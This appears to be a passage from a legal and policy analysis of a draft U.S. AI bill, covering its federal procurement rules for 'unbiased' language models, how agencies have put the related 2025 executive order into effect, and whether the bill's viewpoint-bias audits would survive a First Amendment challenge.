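For most of its history, the FTC had some independence from the White House because a president could remove its commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that limit by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The FTC published its proposed AI statement two days later, after a 2–0 vote.

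A president can now dismiss commissioners who refuse to investigate a company, or who insist on investigating one the president wants to protect. This strengthens Jones Walker's worry that a new administration could use enforcement of bias rules as a weapon. The audit reports would cover discrimination against either side, but the president could influence which reports led to an investigation.

The president in question would probably not be Trump. Section 801 gives no date for the first yearly audit, so a provider could reasonably take a year after the Act took effect to finish it. With 180 days before the Act takes effect and another 180 for reporting, the first reports could arrive about two years after enactment. The draft is very unlikely to become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, so an illustrative timetable might start that March:

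| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The bill becomes law | | 1 March 2027 |
| Title VIII takes effect | 180 days | 28 August 2027 |
| Providers finish their first audits | One year | 28 August 2028 |
| Providers send their first reports to the FTC | 180 days | 24 February 2029 |

Some providers might report sooner, but others would start later if the FTC was slow to decide which systems were high-risk. On this timetable, the first reports would be due five weeks after the next president took office on 20 January 2029. Blackburn proposed the audits to protect conservatives, but if that president were a Democrat, he or she could dismiss the commissioners who would decide what to do with the audits.

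## The limits on which AI models federal agencies may buy

The purchasing limits in Title XVI of Senator Blackburn's draft could bind agencies within six months of the draft becoming law, while the first political audits might not reach the FTC until 2029. President Trump already imposed nearly the same limits by executive order in July 2025. Title XVI has one section, 1601, which is about five pages long.

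### The seven principles

Under section 1601, the head of an agency "may only procure" a large language model that its makers developed in accordance with seven "unbiased artificial intelligence principles":

- (A) truthfulness when a user asks for facts or analysis
- (B) priority for historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity
- (C) acknowledgement of uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
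- (D) ideological neutrality
- (E) nonpartisanship
- (F) no manipulation in favour of "an ideological dogma, such as diversity, equity, and inclusion"
- (G) no intentionally coded partisan or ideological judgements in an output that the user did not prompt or cannot readily see

Principles (A) to (C) concern truthfulness, and (D) to (G) concern neutrality. Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies are meant to improve the representation and treatment of groups such as women and racial minorities.

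The draft doesn't define "ideological neutrality". Principle (G) covers only judgements that a developer builds in on purpose, but (D) has no such limit, so it could also cover a slant that nobody intended. Researchers have found a left lean in nearly all the leading models they have tested, so a strict reading of (D) might leave agencies with nothing to buy. The words "developed in accordance with" allow a looser reading, in which a developer complies by aiming for neutrality even if the model falls short. But the draft also requires each contract to state that the model itself complies, which is harder to promise.

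The limits would apply to executive departments, military departments, independent agencies such as NASA, and corporations that the government wholly owns. They would cover every language model these bodies buy, including one that only sorts maintenance requests, but would not automatically cover image generators or models that an agency builds itself.

The draft limits which models agencies may buy, and its principle (F) prohibits manipulating answers in favour of a dogma. A model could therefore still explain the case for DEI to an employee who asked for it. This is narrower than Tech Policy Press's description of the draft as forbidding "the use of large language models" that feature ideological dogma.

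### Guidance and contract terms

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, would have 120 days from enactment to issue guidance. Agencies would then have 90 days to adopt procedures for checking that the models they buy comply. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the guidance would be due on 29 June, the purchasing limit would take effect with the rest of the Act on 28 August, and the procedures would be due by 27 September. Agencies might therefore have to obey the limit for about a month before they were required to have procedures for applying it.

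Section 1601 requires the guidance to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors take different approaches. OMB could therefore accept a short written explanation from a vendor or ask for the results of a test with hundreds of political questions.

The guidance must also make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. Under federal law, these include systems involved in intelligence, weapons or the command of troops, but not routine business systems. A model that analyses intercepted messages could therefore get an exception, but one that answers soldiers' questions about their pay could not. Any exception would apply only if OMB wrote it into the guidance.

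After OMB issued the guidance, agencies would have to include two terms in every new federal contract for a language model. The first would require the model to comply with the principles. The second would require the vendor to pay "decommissioning costs" if the agency ended the contract because the vendor violated it and did not fix the violation within a reasonable time. Agencies would also have to add both terms to existing contracts where practicable.

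The draft doesn't define or cap decommissioning costs. They would presumably cover removing a model from the agency's systems, and perhaps moving its data to a replacement. The wording applies when an agency ends a contract over "noncompliance by the vendor with the contract", so a vendor that lost its contract over poor security rather than bias might owe these costs too.

Nobody could sue to enforce section 1601, because it creates no right against the government "or any other person". A vendor that lost a contract over alleged bias would have to rely on ordinary contract and procurement law.

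### Proving neutrality by disclosure

The guidance must let vendors show that a model meets principles (D) to (G) by "being transparent about ideological judgments". A vendor would do this by disclosing the system prompt, the specifications (documents that set out how the developer wants the model to behave), evaluations or other relevant documentation. A vendor could submit evaluations such as the bias tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2025.

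Section 1601 doesn't entitle a vendor to prove that its model meets the three principles on truthfulness by handing over documents, though an agency could still look at accuracy tests. Treating truthfulness differently from political bias is sensible, because a buyer who knows about a political preference can allow for it, but a vendor's explanation of where a wrong date in a briefing came from doesn't make the date right.

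The effect of a disclosure is less clear. The phrase "by being transparent" supports a generous reading, in which a vendor satisfies all four neutrality principles by revealing its model's ideological judgements. Oddly, a model with an openly socialist system prompt would then count as ideologically neutral. The word "show" supports a stricter reading, in which the documents are only evidence and an agency that dislikes what it finds in them can refuse to buy the model.

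The draft also doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. Principle (G) depends on what is available to "the end user", presumably the person typing the question. But a company bidding for a contract would naturally send its documents to the official making the purchase (the contracting officer), so the employees who later use the model might never see them.

### How the draft differs from the executive order

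Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Some press reports date it to December 2025, probably because OMB issued its guidance and Trump signed a separate order against state AI laws that month. The government technology news site MeriTalk gives the right dates in its article on Blackburn's draft.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says the draft "codifies" the order, and much of section 1601 does repeat it word for word, including the 120-day and 90-day deadlines and the rule on decommissioning costs. The differences are mostly small, but a few could matter:

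| | July 2025 order | Section 1601 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | Two: "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | Seven, made by splitting up the two |
| Neutrality | Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas | Neutrality, nonpartisanship and the absence of manipulation are separate principles |
| DEI | The only named dogma, with a description | The only named dogma, without a description |
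| Built-in judgements | Allowed if the user prompted the judgements or can readily find them | Allowed if the user prompted the output or can readily see it |
| What disclosure achieves | Meets a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" | Shows that a model meets all four neutrality principles |
| Government Accountability Office | Not covered | Apparently covered |

The change to built-in judgements looks like a drafting mistake. Under the order, a developer may give a model a political opinion if the user asked for that opinion or can easily find out about it. The draft applies this test to the model's output instead. A chatbot's answers are nearly always prompted by the user and visible on screen, so principle (G), read literally, would hardly ever apply. A hidden instruction to favour one party's tax plan would satisfy (G), though it would still violate (E), on nonpartisanship.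 OMB would probably interpret the sentence as the order intended, but Blackburn's drafters could have avoided the problem by copying the order's wording exactly.

The order's description of DEI would also disappear. That description includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and the use of concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also gives three examples of models that went wrong. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three examples involve pictures, although the order's limits apply to models that generate text.

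Without the description, vendors would know less about what to avoid, but they also would not face a list that treats some subjects of academic research as ideology. For instance, economists have run many experiments on racial discrimination in hiring, and a truthful answer about them might have to mention unconscious bias as one possible explanation.

The bill also omits Trump's statement in the order that the government should be reluctant to regulate how AI models work when private customers buy them. The order presents the limits as a choice about the government's own purchases. That statement would be hard to reconcile with Title VIII of the bill, which imposes political audits on private companies.

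The draft covers the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, probably by accident. The order cites only the part of a legal definition that covers the executive branch, while the draft cites the whole definition, which also includes the Office.

### What a statute would add

A president can revoke an executive order alone, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's main order on AI, but only Congress could repeal section 1601. OMB's current guidance will also expire on 11 December 2027 unless its director extends it, whereas the draft has no expiry date.

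But a later president would have a lot of control over how the limits worked. The president could have OMB rewrite the guidance, including how much evidence of neutrality a vendor must supply. The statute would still name DEI as an example of dogma, but the words "such as" allow others, and a Democratic administration might add Christian nationalism. An administration that disliked the limits could also apply them half-heartedly. Since section 1601 gives nobody a right to enforce it, a conservative group would struggle to get a court to intervene.

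Two House bills from 2025 have the same aim. Representative Jimmy Patronis's H.R. 4873, *To codify Executive Order 14319* (U.S. Congress, 2025), has one operative sentence. It would give the entire order, including its description of DEI, "the force and effect of law".

H.R. 5315, the *Fair Artificial Intelligence Realization Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is closer to Blackburn's approach. Representative Harriet Hageman introduced it on 11 September 2025. It turns the order into four principles, keeps the original wording on built-in judgements and expressly excludes the Government Accountability Office. It is much stricter on vendors, with no disclosure route, period for fixing problems, allowance for technical limitations or exception for national security, though it doesn't make them pay decommissioning costs. Both bills went to the House oversight committee and will lapse if the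 current Congress doesn't pass them.

### What agencies have done under the order

OMB's director, Vought (2025), issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. He told agencies to put the principles into new contracts at once and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. He repeated the order's neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI".

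Vought set two levels of disclosure. At a minimum, an agency must ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as those using matched political requests. An agency can therefore buy a model without seeing its system prompt, the first item section 1601 lists as proof of neutrality.

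The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them anyway. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they get under a free, open-source licence. The guidance says neutrality matters more for some uses than others. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for example, it says truthfulness is likely to be more relevant than neutrality.

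*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the guidance mainly as a set of disclosure duties. That seems right, since Vought didn't set a test that a model must pass. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that this approach lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinize existing contracts.

Some agencies have gone further than the guidance. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting officers, contains a full contract clause. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The vendor must test for bias, check every year that the model still complies, and reveal its system prompts if the department asks.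 If the vendor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract. The clause mentions neither DEI nor decommissioning costs, and it doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, wrote a first draft clause that was in some ways tougher than the order. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) named DEI and banned intentionally encoded ideological judgements, with no exception for those that users had asked for or could find. It also let the government test models with benchmarks it could keep secret, and made vendors liable for decommissioning costs without guaranteeing them time to fix the problem.

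After industry objected, GSA published a revised version on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA removed the reference to DEI, added a cap on costs, and promised vendors written notice and a chance to correct violations. But it specified that vendors must not embed partisan judgements through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that this extended the duty to companies that only configure someone else's model.

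Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints, some about the unbiased AI principles. GSA issued a new version at the end of September that drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the vendor's failings, decommissioning costs can't exceed 25% of the order's value.

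The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it in November to its Schedule contracts, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated deals, and a formal rulemaking is still to come.

For those who want the limits, GSA's retreat is the best argument for putting them in a statute. The order already requires agencies to demand compliance with both principles in every contract for a language model, yet GSA's standard clause now covers little more than truthfulness. An agency that buys through GSA can still require neutrality, but it has to add those terms itself. Section 1601 would require neutrality terms by law, and GSA might also have to give up its 25% cap.

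Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the order has changed what agencies buy. A contracting officer who thinks a model is biased can choose another bidder, and vendors' disclosures may stay private. GSA's first draft, for example, would have required the government to keep vendors' confidential documents secret unless a law required their release. The best-known break between the government and an AI company was over the company's limits on military uses of its models, not political bias. In early 2026, the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls a "very public breakup".

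### A system prompt that asks for variety

Suppose a vendor sells the Department of Labor a writing assistant whose system prompt includes the line "When you describe people, vary their race, sex and age." An employee asks it for profiles of ten imaginary factory workers for a safety manual. The assistant writes about a mixed group, although the employee didn't ask for one.

The profiles are fiction, so they don't violate the principles on truthfulness. Whether they violate principle (F) depends on whether the instruction counts as manipulation in favour of DEI. The vendor would say it only wants to stop the model from writing about the same kind of worker ten times. An official could reply that the order's description of DEI includes manipulating racial or sexual representation, and that Blackburn meant to codify the order.

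A vendor that has kept the prompt secret is in a weak position. The department might discover the instruction by asking for hundreds of profiles and noticing that the mix is suspiciously even. It could then declare a violation and give the vendor time to correct it. The vendor could keep the contract by deleting the instruction. If it refused, the department could end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning.

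Suppose the vendor gave the department the full system prompt before signing and put a copy in the assistant's help menu. On the generous reading of section 1601, the vendor has shown that it meets principles (D) to (G), and it can keep the instruction. An employee who wants ten workers of the same age can ask for them. On the stricter reading, the department could still decide that the instruction promotes DEI and refuse to buy. Even then, the vendor would be better off, because it would learn this before signing the contract.

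Disclosure wouldn't help if the same instruction made the assistant inaccurate. All 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence were white men. If an employee asked for short biographies of the signers and the assistant described some as women, it would violate principles (A) and (B). A careful vendor would limit the instruction to invented people whose traits the user hasn't specified.

The outcome could also differ under the contract terms agencies use now. The Department of Energy's clause requires vendors to reveal system prompts on request, but disclosure is not a defence. If department officials thought the instruction promoted an ideology, the disclosed prompt would be evidence against the vendor. GSA's current clause no longer bans embedded judgements, but the government could still suspend the assistant.

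### The objection to naming DEI

Section 1601 gives only one example of an ideological dogma, DEI, which comes from the left. Critics see this as partisan in itself. With only that example, a contracting officer checking for dogma will probably look hardest for left-wing bias. A vendor worried about its contract will do the same, and may train its model to avoid the topics of race and sex even when they are relevant. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

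Defenders can reply that "such as" introduces an example, not a complete list. Principle (F) would equally prohibit a model from inserting white nationalism into its answers, and (E) protects both parties. Lawmakers also often name the problem that prompted a law, and this problem was real. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024 after it produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Some people who were not critics of DEI also found those images absurd.

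The reply is correct about what the words cover, but it doesn't show that the example is needed. Vought, the Department of Energy and GSA all wrote neutrality rules without it, and the Department of Energy's clause is more demanding than the order in several respects. Even Blackburn's press release refers only to "ideological biases". Deleting "such as diversity, equity, and inclusion" would remove the clearest sign that the drafters had one side in mind, and DEI would still be covered wherever it amounted to a dogma. Adding an example from the right would also answer the objection, though Congress might find it harder to agree on one.

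## Whether the audits would survive a First Amendment challenge

Title VIII would apply even to companies that sell nothing to the government, and it would have auditors check whether their software favours some opinions over others. A company could challenge it under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. No court has ruled on a law quite like this one, but precedents suggest that the audit duty would probably survive for software that ranks job applicants and not for a chatbot that discusses politics.

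### Whether a model's answers are speech

A language model has no constitutional rights, so a challenge would have to rest on its developer's rights as a speaker or its users' rights as readers.

xAI set out the developer's case in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), developers make value judgements at every stage of building a model. They choose the training text, write sample answers for the model to imitate, reward some kinds of answer over others, and add a system prompt. One of Grok's prompts tells it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. xAI argues that these choices are as expressive as a newspaper editor's.

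The argument relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws on social media. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and ranks other people's posts by its own standards. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". The Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. Justice Samuel Alito dismissed the rest of the majority's reasoning as nonbinding.

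Some of the justices also doubted that this reasoning covers every algorithm. Kagan set aside feeds that respond only to what users do and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, imagined a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts are hateful. She wasn't sure that a human being with First Amendment rights would have made the choice to remove those posts. Alito added that the programmers of such systems often don't understand the systems' decisions.

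If courts ask Barrett's question about political audits, a developer that deliberately trains a chatbot to argue for socialism has a strong claim to protection, because it has made an expressive choice. The claim is weaker if the chatbot leans left only because of the text the developer gathered from the internet. The First Amendment may therefore give the most protection to deliberate slant, the kind that supporters of the audits fear most.

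In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, took up Barrett's question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2025). Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech. The two sides announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

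Conway's ruling has attracted a lot of criticism, including from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without First Amendment protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) likewise argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it otherwise would let officials decide what a chatbot may answer.

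These warnings are persuasive for political answers. If a chatbot's words were not speech, Congress could presumably forbid chatbots to criticize senators. Users' interest in receiving the answers also doesn't depend on a human having written them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights.

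Later cases have not settled the question. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies in a case about their algorithms. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the decision, summarizes it as protecting a company's choice to block speech but not to recommend it. In September, a judge in Minnesota refused to suspend a state ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. xAI had argued that the ban restricts speech, but according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and didn't discuss whether its argument was likely to succeed. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI is also using a First Amendment defence, in a suit by the widow of a man killed in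 a shooting at Florida State University, and that she opposes it.

Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a September 2026 panel that some of what developers do is expressive (transcribed in Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). She rejected both the view that everything an AI system produces is speech and the view that nothing is. That seems right, and it matters for Title VIII because the audits would cover very different kinds of systems.

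### What the government can make a company disclose

The First Amendment also limits compelled speech, meaning speech that the government forces someone to make, such as a provider's report to the FTC. A court would first have to choose one of three tests for that requirement:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, without an undue burden |
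| *Central Hudson* | Most other rules on commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most rules that single out speech for its content, or compel speech that isn't commercial | A compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it |

The choice often decides the case, because laws usually survive *Zauderer* and rarely survive strict scrutiny.

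*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court ruled that the state could require him to say so.

The Court limited that principle in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics run by opponents of abortion to post a notice about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. Only the second reason would help an AI company, since its audit report would be about its own product.

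The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The law didn't require them to change their policies. The court still applied strict scrutiny, because the law made companies reveal their opinions on contested subjects and the reports weren't commercial speech. It found this part of the law probably unconstitutional, and California later agreed not to enforce it.

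This is probably the most damaging precedent for section 801. Both laws require regular reports to a regulator on how a company treats opinions, and neither requires a company to change anything. Section 801 is easier to defend in one respect, because X would have had to explain its own definition of hate speech, whereas an AI provider would mostly pass on an outside auditor's findings, and section 801 would let it add that it disagreed with them.

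### Whether a bias report is factual and uncontroversial

Some audit results are plainly factual, such as a count of how often a résumé screener treated matched résumés differently. Another auditor could check that count using the same résumés. Although the results concern politics, people who disagree about politics could still agree on the count.

A statement that the screener "discriminates by viewpoint" is less clearly factual, because the company would first have to accept a definition of discrimination. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., made a similar distinction in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), when it struck down a requirement that companies describe some products as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The phrase linked the products to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the court objected to making a company pass moral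 judgement on its own goods.

The problem is worse for chatbots, because a finding that an essay on voter ID is slanted depends on how strong the auditor thinks the arguments on each side are. xAI makes this point against Colorado, which wanted developers to disclose how they dealt with "algorithmic discrimination". It cites research cataloguing dozens of ways to measure fairness to argue that the subject is controversial. It also borrows another appeals court's definition, under which a statement is uncontroversial only if nobody disputes its truth in good faith and it isn't central to a live political or moral debate. A report on a chatbot's politics would probably not meet the second condition.

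The FTC could reduce this problem by asking only for test methods and counts. Section 801 requires a report on "the results" of the audit and doesn't require the company to call itself biased, so a court that wanted to uphold the provision could read it as requiring only that information.

### California's law on training data

A March 2026 decision in another xAI lawsuit was more encouraging for Blackburn. xAI was challenging a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) described the law as modest but thought the suit worth following for its constitutional arguments.

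Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He saw some appeal in applying *Zauderer* but thought *Central Hudson* fitted better because the law did not concern misleading advertisements. He also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had gathered more evidence.

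Two parts of his reasoning would be hard to apply to section 801. He emphasized that nothing in California's law suggested an attempt to influence what models say, whereas section 801 specifically targets viewpoint. He also relied on the information's value to customers, but under Title VIII the reports would go only to the FTC. That would spare companies some embarrassment while weakening the argument that the reports help people choose a product.

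xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and California's law remains in force in the meantime, according to the Institute for Law & AI. One brief in the appeal, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the court should apply *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports California. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues for "substantial leeway" for laws that provide accurate and useful information about commercial products. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, section 801 would have a better chance, though the government would still have to explain how a report that customers can't read informs them.

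### Why a rule about viewpoint is risky

Applied to a chatbot, section 801 at least singles out speech by its subject, which is enough to make courts suspicious even if the section favours no viewpoint. An auditor would have to read the chatbot's answers and judge the opinions in them, but the audit would not cover other faults, such as bad medical advice.

A challenger would find it harder to show that section 801 favours one side, because its wording protects progressives as much as conservatives. The challenger could cite Blackburn's promises to protect conservatives, but courts are reluctant to strike down a law because of one legislator's statements. But the challenger might not need to prove favouritism. The wording of the Texas law in *Moody* also protected every viewpoint, and the majority still rejected the state's aim of changing the balance of opinion on private platforms.

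Under strict scrutiny, the government would need a compelling reason for the audits and would have to show that nothing less intrusive would work. After *Moody*, wanting chatbots to be more balanced would be unlikely to count as a compelling reason. Preventing false advertising is a better reason, but only some companies advertise neutrality. It would also be less intrusive for the government to test public chatbots itself, as the Stanford researchers did. xAI makes the same argument against Colorado and adds that many developers and academics already publish bias tests.

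*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) is the main precedent on laws that require balance. Florida law entitled political candidates to reply free of charge in any newspaper that attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, demanded that the Miami Herald print his replies to two hostile editorials. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because it took decisions about content away from editors. The Court also worried that editors who had to print replies might conclude that "the safe course is to avoid controversy".

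Section 801 doesn't require a chatbot to print anyone's reply, so the main holding of *Tornillo* doesn't apply directly, but the Court's concern that regulation would lead publishers to avoid controversy is still relevant. The maker of an AI civics tutor might find it easier to block questions about voter ID than to defend the tutor's answers to an auditor every year.

Supporters of forced balance sometimes cite *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), which upheld a rule that broadcasters must cover public issues fairly. The Supreme Court based that decision on the shortage of radio frequencies and in 1997 declined to extend it to the internet. Chatbots don't depend on scarce frequencies either, so *Red Lion* would probably not help much.

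### The best case for upholding the audits

The government would first point out that Title VIII doesn't prohibit any opinion or make a company change its product. The audit report would go to a regulator, so the company, unlike the clinics in *NIFLA*, wouldn't have to show its customers a message it dislikes.

That is a real difference, but the Ninth Circuit has given it little weight. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a separate case from xAI's and X's, concerned a California children's privacy law that required companies to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Companies had to give the reports to the attorney general on request, but the law kept them confidential. The court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions about the harm that speech might do.

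A better argument is that governments routinely require companies to file tax returns, accident reports and pollution figures, and few people think each form needs to survive strict scrutiny. *Moody* also offers some support. The Florida and Texas laws required platforms to explain why they had removed posts, and the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether this requirement would unduly burden expression, citing *Zauderer*. The Court therefore seems willing to consider the *Zauderer* test outside advertising, although xAI argues that the test applies only there.

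The government's best argument is that many high-risk systems mainly engage in conduct rather than speech. An employer's rejection of an applicant is conduct, even if software puts the decision into words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" and still be a regulation of conduct. On that reasoning, Congress could require a report on how an employer's software treats applicants, just as it has long allowed a federal agency to collect figures on the race and sex of large employers' staff.

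The weak point in this argument is that Title VIII doesn't prohibit political discrimination. Courts accept reporting duties most readily when the reports help enforce a rule about conduct, and the title contains no such rule. The government could answer that Congress may collect information before deciding whether to legislate. But a ban on political discrimination in hiring would make the audits easier to defend, even though it would burden companies much more than the audits do.

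### Applying the tests to a résumé screener

The free speech claim for software that screens job applicants is modest. The software typically scores applicants or sorts them into groups, and an employer uses the result to decide whom to interview. xAI would disagree. It argues that Grok's "responses, predictions, explanations, and recommendations" are all speech, and it says that human resources staff use Grok to screen résumés. But a law about what an employer does with a recommendation isn't mainly about the ideas in it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge has let a discrimination lawsuit proceed against a company whose software screens applicants.

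The compelled report is also easier to justify. An auditor can state the result as a count of matched résumés. The public can't easily run that test because the software is inside employers' hiring systems, so an outside audit may be the only practical way to get the information. A court would probably apply *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*, and the government would have a good chance of winning under either.

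Some employers would have a stronger objection. Suppose a Republican campaign wrote its own software to choose staff, and the software preferred Republicans. The campaign has a constitutional right to associate with people who share its beliefs, yet an audit would make it report that preference. A court could exempt organizations like this without striking down the audit requirement for a supermarket chain.

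### Applying them to a chatbot

A chatbot that writes about abortion or taxes resembles a magazine more than a hiring manager. People use it to read what it writes, and the developer has often decided how it should handle such topics. If Congress required the *National Review* to have its articles audited each year for viewpoint discrimination and send the results to the FTC, a court would almost certainly strike down the requirement, even if the magazine could ignore the findings. The government would have to show why a chatbot is different.

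The government could argue that people expect a chatbot to be impartial, or that no human chose the sentences an auditor would object to. Both arguments have some merit, and *Garcia* shows that a judge might accept the second. But neither is a reason for the government to require the company's own report when anyone can question the chatbot. If a court accepted that the answers were speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, and the audit requirement would probably fail.

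Many products fall between these examples. The same version of Grok can rank job applicants and argue about abortion. Since section 801 defines risk by "deployment context", the FTC could require an audit of Grok's use in hiring but not of its political answers. This would avoid many of the constitutional problems, though it would also exclude the chatbot answers that prompted Blackburn's campaign.

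A challenge to the entire audit duty would probably fail. *Moody* made it hard to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds, because the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and Title VIII could cover power grids, credit scoring and police software as well as chatbots. A chatbot developer would have a better chance arguing that the duty is unconstitutional as applied to its own product. But it might have to wait until the FTC had designated that product as high-risk, since a court could otherwise find the dispute hypothetical.

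### Vagueness and the fear of the FTC

A law can also be unconstitutional if it is too vague for people to know what it requires, and courts apply this test more strictly when the law affects speech. xAI complains that Colorado's law left terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" for the attorney general to define. Title VIII leaves much the same decision to the FTC and doesn't define "viewpoint discrimination".

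Judge Bernal's decision in California shows how a court might respond to a vagueness challenge. When xAI objected to the phrase "high-level summary", he answered that a list of topics followed it, but Section 801 has no such list. Still, a court is less likely to strike down the whole duty as vague because Title VIII doesn't penalize bias itself or fine companies for innocent mistakes. The FTC could also remove much of the vagueness by publishing definitions before it enforced anything.

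Vagueness would still affect what companies let their products say. A developer that doesn't know what an auditor will count as bias has a reason to avoid anything that might qualify. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It would be strongest if companies thought the FTC would punish them for an unwelcome result.

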